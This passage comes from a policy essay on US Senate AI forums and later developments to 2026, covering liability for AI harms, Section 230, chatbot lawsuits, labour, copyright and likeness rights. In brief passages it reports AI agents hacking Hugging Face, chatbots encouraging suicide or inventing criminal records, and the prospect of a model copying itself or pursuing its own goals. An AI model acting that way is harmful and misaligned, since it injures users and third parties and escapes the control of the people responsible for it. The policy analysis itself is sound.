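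| The data was correct, but the model often garbled numbers, and its developer knew this and gave no warning | The model developer |
| The developer warned against medical use, but the pharmacy went ahead without having a pharmacist check the answers | The deployer |
| The customer knowingly gave a false age to get round a safety check | The user |

This is a fair way to divide responsibility, but someone first has to find out which of these things happened. The customer wouldn't have access to the training data or the developer's tests. Jain acknowledged that people may not even know a company has used AI on them, let alone what part it played in the harm.

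In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "Privacy and Liability"*, Daniel Castro, a vice president of ITIF, argued that liability should fall mainly on deployers, which he called operators. The same language model might run a customer service chatbot and a medical application, he said, so its developer could not foresee every risk. He wanted regulators to ask whether an operator had taken reasonable steps, and to penalize negligence more heavily than honest mistakes. This approach suits a case where a pharmacy using the model ignored a warning, but it is less fair if the model had a hidden fault that the pharmacy had little chance of finding.

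Even Castro's rule would not let the largest AI companies avoid liability entirely. OpenAI both operates ChatGPT and develops the model behind it, so it would be responsible as the operator. The rule would mainly protect a developer when other companies build on its model. The operator of an open-weight model might be an anonymous criminal with no money, in which case victims might get nothing.

Chris Lewis, president of the consumer group Public Knowledge, wanted both developers and deployers to be liable. He thought users should be responsible for their own malicious or careless acts, but not for flaws they could not detect. He expected how liability was divided between developer and deployer to depend on the facts of each case, and asked Congress to give judges guidelines for dividing it.

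The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, also wanted victims to be able to sue both the developer and the business using the software. It argued that a business that lets software make its decisions should not be able to blame the software, and it expected companies to pass liability back and forth through contracts that victims could not follow. Its members had a financial interest in this position because they earn their living from lawsuits, but the problem with contracts is real, since a powerful developer can insist that small customers cover its legal costs if anything goes wrong.

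Arnold proposed limiting such contracts and introducing joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the full sum from any company that shares responsibility. Suppose the pharmacy's customer loses $4 million and a court holds the pharmacy 60% responsible, the developer 30% and the data supplier 10%. If the pharmacy is bankrupt and the others pay only their own shares, the customer gets $1.6 million. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect all $4 million from the developer.

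One objection to the rule is that the developer would pay mostly for other people's mistakes. Arnold argued that large developers are often better able to prevent harm than the smaller businesses that victims are likely to sue first. The rule would also encourage developers to check how customers use their models, although they might refuse to serve small businesses that could not pay a share of the damages.

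### How well existing law copes

Shapiro thought existing product liability law could handle AI, since courts had already adapted it to many other technologies. He mainly wanted protection from unfounded lawsuits. His association's policy framework included a safe harbour, or legal protection, for companies that met an accepted standard for managing AI risks. Companies could certify their own compliance or have an outside body do it.

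A safe harbour can encourage useful precautions, but only if the standard requires them. If the standard left out the $2 million precaution in the earlier example, a developer could get certified, skip the precaution and be protected from the resulting claims. Self-certification makes this more likely, because nobody outside the company has to check the work.

Lewis and Jain also wanted to start from existing laws, such as those on discrimination and fraud, but Jain warned that some of these might not clearly cover companies that develop or deploy AI. Lewis wanted an expert regulator for digital platforms, partly because other agencies would need help understanding AI. He was willing to let the regulator create safe harbours where appropriate, which would give the government rather than industry control over the standard.

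The trial lawyers did not want victims to depend on regulators, which can be short of money and whose priorities change with each administration. They were especially concerned about forced arbitration, in which a company's terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. They asked Congress to ban it in AI cases and to preserve people's rights under state law.

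Arnold agreed that existing law would often work, but expected it to fail in some of the most serious cases. If a terrorist used a model to make a weapon, a court might treat the terrorist's crime as the sole legal cause and find the developer not liable. The terrorist would probably have too little money to compensate the victims. A court might also excuse a developer if a model's unexpected ability caused harm, reasoning that nobody could have foreseen it.

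Arnold therefore recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The same rule would apply if a model copied itself elsewhere or pursued goals of its own, and developers could not escape liability by blaming the model. Claimants would not have to prove that a developer should have foreseen the danger, but the developer might still be unable to pay.

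Arnold suggested that Congress consider making developers strictly liable when criminals misuse stolen model weights, but noted that developers could avoid this liability by publishing their weights, because public weights can't be stolen. Extending liability to published weights would close that gap but could discourage useful open research. As a possible compromise, Arnold proposed applying the rule only to the largest developers.

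### Why generated text fits Section 230 badly

Under Section 230, an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a false accusation on a forum, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but usually not the forum. The law defines a content provider as anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

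According to Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, Congress passed Section 230 so that online services could moderate users' posts without becoming legally responsible for them. A court had held the online service Prodigy responsible because it moderated posts, which gave other services a reason not to moderate at all. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court interpreted Section 230 more broadly, so that a service kept its protection even if it knew about a harmful post and left it up. Before the law, a distributor such as a bookshop could be liable for material it knew to be harmful.

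Text from a chatbot does not fit this division between an author and a host. If someone asks ChatGPT about a neighbour and the answer includes a made-up criminal record, the user supplied only the question. OpenAI trained the model, adjusted its behaviour and put it on the market, so the company is at least partly responsible for the answer. At the May 2023 hearing, Altman told Lindsey Graham that he did not think Section 230 was the right framework.

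Castro acknowledged that many legal observers thought Section 230 did not cover generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and he wanted Congress to extend the law to it. Section 230 protects a search engine when its results include a defamatory extract from someone else's website, and he argued that a chatbot was doing something similar when it answered a question using outside sources. Without the same protection, search companies that added AI answers could face many expensive lawsuits.

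The comparison works when a chatbot accurately quotes or summarises a web page, but works badly when it makes something up or encourages a distressed user to commit suicide, because no other website supplied the harmful words. Castro's amendment would have protected content that a service generated automatically using other people's information. A model learns almost everything from other people's writing, so a court might apply such wording to nearly all of the model's output.

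Arnold, Lewis and the trial lawyers all opposed protection for AI-generated content. They therefore disagreed with Castro more over what the law should be than over its current meaning. Carson thought the wording was clear but still wanted Congress to confirm it, because *Zeran* had shown how far courts might extend the law. He would have kept the protection for websites that merely host something a user made with AI.

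### The bills in Congress

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in June 2023. It would have removed online services' Section 230 immunity from claims involving their use or supply of generative AI. The trial lawyers supported it at the sixth forum. In December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a faster procedure that any senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

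The bill would have removed a defence without creating a new right to sue, so victims would still have had to prove their case under other laws. Durbin and Hawley went further in 2025 with the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let victims bring product liability claims under federal law. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared a harmful chatbot to a defective toy car, since parents can already sue the car's manufacturer. Durbin had announced the bill at a hearing where three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children.

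The AI LEAD Act treats AI as a product, as Arnold had advised. The trial lawyers endorsed the Act, although they had told the forum that product liability could sometimes make things harder for victims. They gave the example of self-driving cars, where technology companies had argued that every crash should be a product liability case. Injured people would then have to prove a fault in the technology instead of relying on ordinary motoring law. Product liability helps victims most when it adds to their existing rights rather than replacing them.

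On 18 March 2026 Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page draft of the Trump America AI Act. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that victims could sue developers for negligence, under strict liability or for breach of warranty. They could claim for psychological, financial and reputational harm as well as physical injury. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", they would not have to prove that a safer one existed.

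Blackburn's draft also included two measures Arnold had recommended: joint and several liability, and limits on the contracts companies could use to avoid responsibility. A deployer that substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it would have the same liability as a developer. This could apply in the pharmacy case if the pharmacy had retrained the model or removed its safety checks.

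The draft would also repeal Section 230 completely after two years. If Section 230 does not protect AI-generated text, repeal would do little to help people harmed by chatbots and would mainly affect social media and other sites that host people's posts. A narrower law could exclude generative AI from Section 230 while keeping the protection for those sites.

Cruz chaired a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on Section 230 the same day. LaCasse's *Section 230 at 30* reports that Cruz opposed full repeal because he expected platforms to censor more speech to avoid lawsuits. Daphne Keller of Stanford University thought repeal would create legal costs that the largest companies could survive but their smaller rivals could not. Opponents of licensing had made a similar argument about rules for AI developers. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, answered that companies protected by federal law had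 little reason to fix harm to children.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for parents whose children died by suicide after heavy use of social media or chatbots, told senators how he tried to avoid Section 230. He sued companies over design choices, such as endless scrolling and notifications, rather than over what other users posted. He said this approach had some success.

By the autumn of 2026, senators were also asking who should pay when an AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents. Techdirt reported that a federal appeals court ruled in August that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Its editor, Mike Masnick, pointed out that it was difficult to work out which person.

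In September, Hawley proposed making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then introduced a bill that covered both civil and criminal liability, Edward Graham reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

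Recklessness usually means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. A developer that carelessly failed to notice a danger might therefore be negligent but not reckless. At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability for developers. He also warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a requirement that is hard to apply when software chose the method. Strict liability would avoid arguments about what the developer knew or intended.

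Other senators were discussing a "duty of care". Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might get the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembles the standard of care in negligence, but the government could apply it before anyone was injured, so it could help prevent a catastrophe too large to compensate. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

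In the House, Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act in October to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties can include people who never used an AI system but were harmed by someone else's use of it.

### The lawsuits over chatbots

Courts have begun to rule on harm caused by AI without new legislation from Congress. In May 2025 a Georgia judge rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, since it had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. The journalist who received the answer had not believed it, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him. Lawsuits under ordinary negligence rules can therefore be hard to win even when a chatbot's answer is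 plainly false.

The same month, a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia continue most of her lawsuit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of them. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. At that early stage, she was not prepared to hold that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the First Amendment. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death.

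By June 2026 courts had refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. This favours the view that Arnold, Lewis and the trial lawyers took in 2023, but a company that loses Section 230 protection still has other defences, so it is not necessarily liable.

A widow is suing OpenAI, saying ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In her next filing, she argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

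The case raises the problem Arnold predicted, because the gunman's crime comes between the chatbot's answers and the victim's death. But unlike the maker of a gun or a toy, OpenAI can see how people use its product, because their conversations with ChatGPT pass through its computers. A court could therefore ask what the company saw, or could reasonably have looked for, before the attack. If the gunman had run an open-weight model on his own machine, its developer would not have seen the conversations.

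*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general announced lawsuits accusing OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe. The attorneys general said the harms included encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. They also accused the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

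OpenAI can contest these allegations. But a state can often win a case about deceptive claims without proving that a product caused a particular person's injury, which is one of the hardest things to prove in a private lawsuit. Four individuals sued OpenAI in San Francisco the same day, and they will probably still have to prove this.

Many of the states' claims resemble earlier ones against social media companies. In June a Los Angeles judge upheld a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman who said she became addicted to their platforms as a child, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. The verdict shows that a jury can hold technology companies responsible for psychological harm. One such award would hardly affect companies this large, but 1,000 would cost $6 billion.

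Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, so courts in nine states are now due to consider many of the same claims, as Bernard and Hendrix noted. The courts could reach different conclusions about the same product. OpenAI might then have to meet the strictest state's standard everywhere or offer different versions of ChatGPT in different states.

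## What are workers and creators owed?

Liability law compensates people after an AI system injures them. Unions and creators also wanted rights that applied earlier, when an employer chose software or a developer collected training data. Todd Young, one of the forums' hosts, said in late November 2023 that "the issue of labor could be one where we see some disagreements" between the parties, though he had not yet seen "those fault lines", according to MeriTalk's *Senate AI Lead Hails Bipartisan Effort Ahead of Forum on IP Copyright*.

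The Hill's *Young says labor issues could lead to bipartisan disagreements on AI regulation* (2023) reported that Young expected senators to compromise less once committees met on television and voters wanted them to fight. The demands were also more divisive than most safety rules, because a duty to bargain gives employees some power over a company's decisions, while a safety test costs the company money. The parties had already split over employees' power in 2021, when the House passed the PRO Act, a bill to make it easier to form unions, with only five Republican votes.

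### What the unions asked for

Five of the fifteen participants at the third forum, on 1 November, came from unions. Much of their evidence concerned software that manages workers.

UNITE HERE (2023), which represents hotel and casino workers, asked more than 100 housekeepers to record their daily assignments. One program made a housekeeper switch between two floors four times, and change wings another three times, to clean 11 rooms. Housekeepers push carts weighing several hundred pounds, so extra trips add to the strain. The union wanted programs to suggest a room order and let workers change it. The union blamed how managers had set up the software, which suggests that asking the housekeepers first would have prevented the problem.

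The Communications Workers of America (CWA) and university researchers surveyed nearly 3,000 of the union's call centre members, according to Salaam's *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Most said that automated feedback on their calls had made work more stressful. Tools that helped them find information for customers improved job satisfaction. The survey relied on union members' accounts of their own jobs, but its mixed results make it more credible than if it had reported only complaints.

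The CWA asked Congress to ban abusive surveillance and let people appeal an AI system's decisions to a human. It also wanted to make AI a mandatory subject of bargaining, so that employers would have to negotiate with their workers' unions over introducing it. That would directly help only workers with a union, and about one in ten American employees belonged to one in 2023. UNITE HERE therefore wanted Congress to pass the PRO Act as well.

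National Nurses United went further in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (Castillo, 2023). It wanted employers to prove that a system was safe, effective and fair for a particular group of patients before using it in their care. Nurses would have a legal right to override the system, and hospitals would have to bargain over AI to take part in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. Castillo's evidence included the sepsis warning tool that Narayanan also criticised, which missed more than 67% of cases in an outside evaluation.

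Castillo's rule puts the burden of proof on the employer, much as Bengio wanted to put it on the developer. Hospital software is easier to test than a frontier model, because researchers can compare patients treated with and without it. But Castillo also argued that no AI could be tuned finely enough to choose the right treatment for an individual patient, and a regulator who accepted that would never approve anything. Nurses miss cases of sepsis too, so a fairer test would be whether patients do better when their nurses have the tool.

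### What employers offered

Employers talked more about skills. Axios (2023) reported that Microsoft planned to propose teaching digital skills and helping smaller businesses train their staff. Mastercard described using AI to match employees to openings inside the company. The HR Policy Association's *Senate Insight Forum on AI and the Workforce* noted that the senators present were more interested in such opportunities than in job losses.

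TechNet, a trade group with three members at the forum, cited Goldman Sachs figures suggesting that AI would complement 63% of American jobs and leave 30% unaffected, Miller reported. The remaining 7% is about 11 million jobs in a workforce of 160 million.

Chris Hyams, chief executive of the job site Indeed, said the company's economists had compared ChatGPT's abilities with the skills listed in 55 million job advertisements. In nearly 20% of jobs, they rated it good or excellent at 80% or more of the required skills. Hyams still expected AI to replace few jobs completely. He accepted informed human oversight of tools that seriously affect people, which put him close to the unions on that point. He also wanted a single standard for every jurisdiction.

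Bargaining was harder to agree on. Robert Atkinson, president of ITIF, accepted that consulting workers could make AI more effective, but feared that unions would oppose any system that eliminated jobs. In testimony to a House committee, Kelley argued that existing laws on discrimination, wages, safety and privacy could deal with most, if not all, misconduct involving AI. Those laws give a housekeeper much less protection from software that makes the work exhausting than from software that discriminates.

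Unions have since won some of what they wanted through contracts. A New York hotel agreement that began in July 2026 requires employers to give 120 days' notice and bargain before introducing new technology or AI (Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, 2026, *Enhanced job security*). Striking nurses in New York that winter carried signs reading "Ask for a real nurse" (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*). Workers without a union still depended on Congress. In the spring, more than 40 organisations asked it to put workers at the centre of AI legislation (Economic Policy Institute, 2026, *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers in federal AI legislation*).

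### Four economists on jobs

Schumer ended the workforce forum by saying everyone could agree that AI posed "a very real and pressing risk" to workers (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks*), but at least two of his guests disagreed. Strain (2023), of the American Enterprise Institute, had called fears of mass unemployment overblown. The next day Atkinson published a list of ten statements from the forum that he rejected.

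Strain argued that technology raises wages by letting workers produce more, and that as workers spend more, businesses hire people to meet the demand. He expected AI to disrupt many occupations without raising unemployment, and noted that 60% of the jobs people held in 2018 did not exist in 1940.

Atkinson (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum on "AI and the Workforce"*, agreed and expected the change to be gradual. He noted that a well-known 2013 study put 47% of American jobs at risk, but employment in insurance underwriting, which the study rated among the occupations most at risk, had grown by 16.4% by the end of 2021. Atkinson wanted Congress to support AI that replaces workers as well as AI that helps them, because customers gain from lower prices. For people who lost their jobs, he wanted better unemployment insurance and retraining.

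Daron Acemoglu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought AI's effect on workers depended on which kind companies built. Acemoglu (2023) estimated in *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum* that automation accounted for 50–70% of the growth in wage inequality between groups of American workers. He expected this inequality to keep growing if companies used AI mainly for automation and surveillance. He wanted public money for research on AI that made workers more capable instead, such as a tool to help an electrician diagnose a rare fault from records of similar cases.

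Acemoglu also blamed the tax system, which he said took 25–30% when a firm employed people but only about 5% when it invested in equipment and computers. Atkinson answered in ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023) that firms could deduct wages immediately but had to spread deductions for machinery over several years. This argument concerns the timing of one deduction, whereas Acemoglu was comparing the whole tax burden. It has also weakened since July 2025, when Congress permanently allowed firms to deduct the full cost of most new equipment at once.

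Atkinson had a better reply on inequality, pointing out that it fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity was growing quickly, and rose after 1980, when productivity growth was slower. Acemoglu explained the difference by saying that the earlier technology had created new tasks for workers as well as removing old ones.

Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, doubted that history was a reliable guide. People have always found new jobs because they could do things machines could not. If machines acquire every human ability, he argued, they will be able to do the new jobs too. Wages would then tend to fall towards the cost of running the machines. If an AI system could do an accountant's work for $5 an hour, few employers would pay a person much more.

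*Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (Korinek, 2023) set out three scenarios, each with a probability of at least 10%: AI developing like earlier technologies, AGI in 20 years, and AGI within five. Korinek proposed a "seed UBI", a very small universal basic income that the government could increase automatically if work disappeared. The government would then already have a working payment system if it needed one. Strain's argument gives no reason to reject this, since it depends on people keeping some advantage over machines, which Korinek questioned.

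Later evidence supports parts of several forecasts. Rinehart (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that businesses were adopting AI unevenly and that a gap remained between its effects on particular tasks and its effects on the whole economy. This fits Atkinson's expectation of gradual change. But Rinehart also said that the workers AI was most likely to replace were not the ones it was helping, which is closer to Acemoglu's concern.

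In August 2025, Stanford economists found a similar pattern in American payroll records. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen in the same way. The study could not prove that AI was the cause, but its results are what one would expect from Acemoglu's theory. They are also compatible with Strain's, because employment of young people can fall in some occupations without total unemployment rising.

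Korinek's fastest scenario runs until November 2028, so these studies cannot rule it out. They measure what employers have done with AI so far, but AI's abilities have been growing faster than its use. Young wanted better figures, and in June 2026 he and two other senators proposed the AI DATA Act, which would modernise federal labour surveys to track AI's effects (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026).

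### Is training on copyrighted work fair use?

Participants at the seventh forum, on 29 November, heard two separate complaints from creators: that developers had trained models on their work without permission or payment, and that AI could imitate a person's voice or face.

The first depends on fair use, a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original.

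Brooks, speaking for Stability AI, argued that training was fair use because a model learns facts, ideas and patterns that copyright does not protect. He compared training to a student learning to read in a library, and said that a properly trained model did not store the works. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild journalists' union, told Miller that AI companies had "wholesale scraped" news sites in breach of their terms of service. He added that nobody knew the full extent because developers did not disclose their training data. Music publishers had sued Anthropic the month before over song lyrics.

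Zach Graves, of the Foundation for American Innovation, thought the courts could settle many of these questions under existing law. Courts have begun to rule on them but have reached different conclusions.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (US, February 2025) | Not fair use: Ross had copied legal summaries to build a competing research tool. Ross appealed. |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US, June 2025) | Training on books was fair use, but building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion. |
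| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US, June 2025) | Meta won because the authors had too little evidence of harm to their market. |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (England, November 2025) | Getty dropped its claim about training. The judge held that the model did not store copies of its photographs. |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany, November 2025) | OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics, which infringed copyright. |

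The same federal court in San Francisco issued the two American rulings of June 2025 two days apart. In Anthropic's case, Judge William Alsup compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write, much as Brooks had. In Meta's, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because no child can produce countless books that compete with the originals. He thought training without permission would often be illegal if authors could show that AI-generated work was damaging their sales. Chhabria's argument is stronger, since fair use depends partly on the market and a model's output can affect it far more than one reader's could.

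The Anthropic settlement covered about 480,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. It compensated authors for piracy and left the ruling on training in place, so a developer that buys and scans each book could rely on the same reasoning and pay only the cover price.

Some companies have chosen to pay for licences. In May 2024 OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Universal Music settled with the AI music company Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music settled with Udio and its rival Suno the next month. These settlements included licences, but the companies did not publish the sums. The New York Times instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft a month after the forum.

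Developers often say they could not get permission for everything they need. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, challenged this at the forum. She told Miller that companies might claim they can't train without huge amounts of data, but "they just don't know how to do it". She thought the fair use debate distracted people from possible technical solutions.

Developers could more easily pay for their training data if they needed less of it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, equivalent to 148 million books of 100,000 tokens each. At the $3,000 a book that Anthropic paid in a piracy settlement, that would cost roughly $444 billion. A licence would normally cost far less than a settlement, and much of the text came from web pages. Still, a developer that needed a thousandth of the data could plausibly pay for all of it. Rudin did not show that anyone could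 build a general-purpose chatbot that way. Acemoglu suggested that nobody had done so partly because free data gives companies little incentive to invest in smaller amounts of better data. He wanted Congress to clarify who owns data so that a market could develop.

At the end of the forum, Schumer said protecting creators might include making developers reveal their training data. In July 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would go further by letting people sue companies that trained AI on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent.

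### Who controls a voice or a face?

Copyright does not cover a person's voice or appearance, so winning the argument over training data would not stop anyone from imitating an actor. SAG-AFTRA had just gone on strike over this and other issues, and its new contract gave members substantial control over digital replicas of themselves. But the contract bound only the studios that signed it, so Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, asked the forum for federal protection against anyone who used a person's voice or likeness without consent.

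Crabtree-Ireland supported the NO FAKES Act, which Senators Chris Coons, Marsha Blackburn, Amy Klobuchar and Thom Tillis had published as a draft in October 2023. The bill would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. He later told a Senate hearing that it was of "existential importance" to his members' livelihoods (Crabtree-Ireland, 2024).

The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, accepted that Congress could stop producers from replacing an actor's performance without permission. Ben Sheffner, its lawyer at the forum, told Miller that the association wanted stronger free-speech protections before it would support the bill. A broad right could let a politician block a satire, or let a dead president's family veto a historical drama. The association also opposed forcing studios to put "made with AI" labels in scenes,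 and thought such a rule might be unconstitutional.

The two sides were much closer than those arguing over training data, because both wanted actors to have some protection and disagreed mainly about exceptions. The bill the sponsors formally introduced in July 2024 included exceptions for news, documentaries, satire and parody, and the association supported it. It expired with that Congress, and the sponsors reintroduced it on 9 April 2025 (SAG-AFTRA, *Keeping Tech in Check*, 2025).

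Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not protect an actor whose cloned voice is used in an advertisement.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* shows what such an actor can do without the NO FAKES Act. Voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage said they had sold recordings for $1,200 and $400 after buyers assured them the use would be limited. They later found that Lovo, an AI company, was selling imitations of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their federal trademark claims and held that copyright did not protect their voices as such, but he let them continue under New York privacy and consumer protection laws. Tennessee passed a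 law against voice cloning in 2024, but actors in states with weaker laws may have no similar claim.

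## Whose arguments prevailed in the Senate

Most of the people who asked the Senate for new federal rules in 2023 had not got them by December 2026. Congress had passed the narrow Take It Down Act, but it had not required licences, settled who is liable for harm or given workers a right to bargain over AI. Opponents of regulation therefore got much of what they wanted, though senators had also heard many arguments for regulation.

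### Who was heard

The first six forums had 108 participants. Industry supplied 44 of them, about 41%, which made it the largest group but not a majority. Civil society supplied nearly 40 and academia 14. Miller counted 13 union representatives among the 127 people who had attended by the end of the seventh forum. People from the same kind of organisation also disagreed with each other. Huddleston and Hewitt, for example, both worked for non-profits but wanted nearly opposite things.

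The balance also varied by subject. Miller thought the last forum, on national security, was perhaps the least balanced. Its 21 participants included two civil society groups, the ACLU and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union. Schumer put his first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had also attended the first forum. Most of the technology companies present asked for more government money to develop AI. Matthew Biggs, who led a union of engineers and other professionals, objected to spending billions of public dollars "with something that we're not even sure about".

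The two civil liberties groups were instead concerned about the broad exemptions for the military and intelligence agencies in the rules that Congress and the White House were writing for government use of AI. Patrick Toomey of the ACLU warned that these agencies were among the government's most advanced users of AI and had hardly any enforceable safeguards. According to Miller, participants spent little time discussing whether the military should expand its use of AI at all.

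Warren and Hawley thought closing the meetings to the public mattered more than who was invited. Warren complained that executives could address senators without facing hard questions. Hawley asked why the Senate would invite the world's biggest monopolists to advise it and then shut the public out. Schumer answered that people would argue more frankly in private, and the committees were still holding public hearings.

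The clash between Harris and Zuckerberg over Llama 2 gives each side some support. It was frank, and the two men might have been more guarded on television. But in a hearing, a senator could at least have asked Harris for written evidence of what the model had produced.

### Leach's study of the public hearings

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers the six public hearings on AI oversight that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which produced about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, then examined the testimony in passages of one to six lines, looking for assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared.

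Leach found three arguments, one of which was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said AI might one day help to cure cancer but that existing systems could not. Blumenthal later included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Even Russell, who feared losing control of AI, valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

Another assumption was that nobody could stop AI's development. Dally told senators that the genie was "already out of the bottle", and Cory Booker used the same image. The last assumption was what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American companies advance American values and that strict regulation would be foreign to the country's traditions. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company that detects deepfakes, contrasted China's "state-driven" approach with a market-driven American one.

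Leach concluded that these beliefs took the place of evidence. Present harms look acceptable if future benefits are enormous and certain, and limiting development looks pointless if it is unstoppable.

The cancer example is persuasive because it shows a senator repeating an industry claim in a stronger form. The study is less convincing about where the other beliefs came from, because senators may have held them already. Booker talked about the genie in May 2023, four months before Dally did. At that same first hearing, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried about AI that would spread the Chinese Communist Party's values, while Gupta did not testify until the fifth.

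Leach coded the testimony alone, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have found the same themes. The study also gives representative examples but does not count how often each belief appeared or how often a witness rejected it. Hartzog, for example, spent much of his testimony arguing that lawmakers should stop treating harmful technologies as inevitable.

The number of witnesses is inconsistent too. Leach says that 21 people testified, but later gives industry "ten of sixteen participants". Ten witnesses would be a 63% majority of 16 but only 48% of 21. For the first five hearings, Leach's appendix places eight witnesses wholly in the technology industry and two more, Marcus and Bengio, partly in it. Both asked for stricter rules than most of the companies did.

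Leach also claims that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI or limit the companies' power. The evidence about Blumenthal is his remark that he did not expect a pause. That was a prediction, and two months later he and Hawley published their licensing framework. Altman had proposed a licensing agency at one of the hearings in the study. Leach could fairly say that neither man wanted to stop AI development, but both proposed limits on the companies.

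### Did interests decide beliefs?

After the forum on long-term risk, Russell told Miller that several people there had put their p(doom) at zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with "a financial interest in the matter". He was a little surprised that senators had invited them. He thought only someone who knew how to control a superhuman system had grounds for scepticism, and nobody at the forum claimed to know how.

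Ng, by contrast, accused large companies of exaggerating the danger to keep out competitors. He suspected some non-profits of exaggerating it too, because frightening forecasts can help them raise money. Participants who spoke to Miller said the group quickly rejected the idea that companies were raising alarm to capture regulators.

Neither man had strong evidence. The senators did not publish the answers, so Russell's account is one participant's impression of people he disagreed with. Anthropic and OpenAI both had representatives there, and the heads of both companies had signed the statement ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They had billions of dollars at stake, yet did not publicly put the risk at zero. Russell may also have had cause and effect reversed, since people who consider AI safe are more likely to invest in it.

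Ng's charge could apply to Russell, whose research centre at Berkeley had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI catastrophe. But it may have chosen Russell because he already shared that worry. How people act when a rule would hurt their interests is better evidence than a thirty-second answer.

### The test in California

California provided such a test in 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down the models they controlled and, from 2026, hire independent auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued violators.

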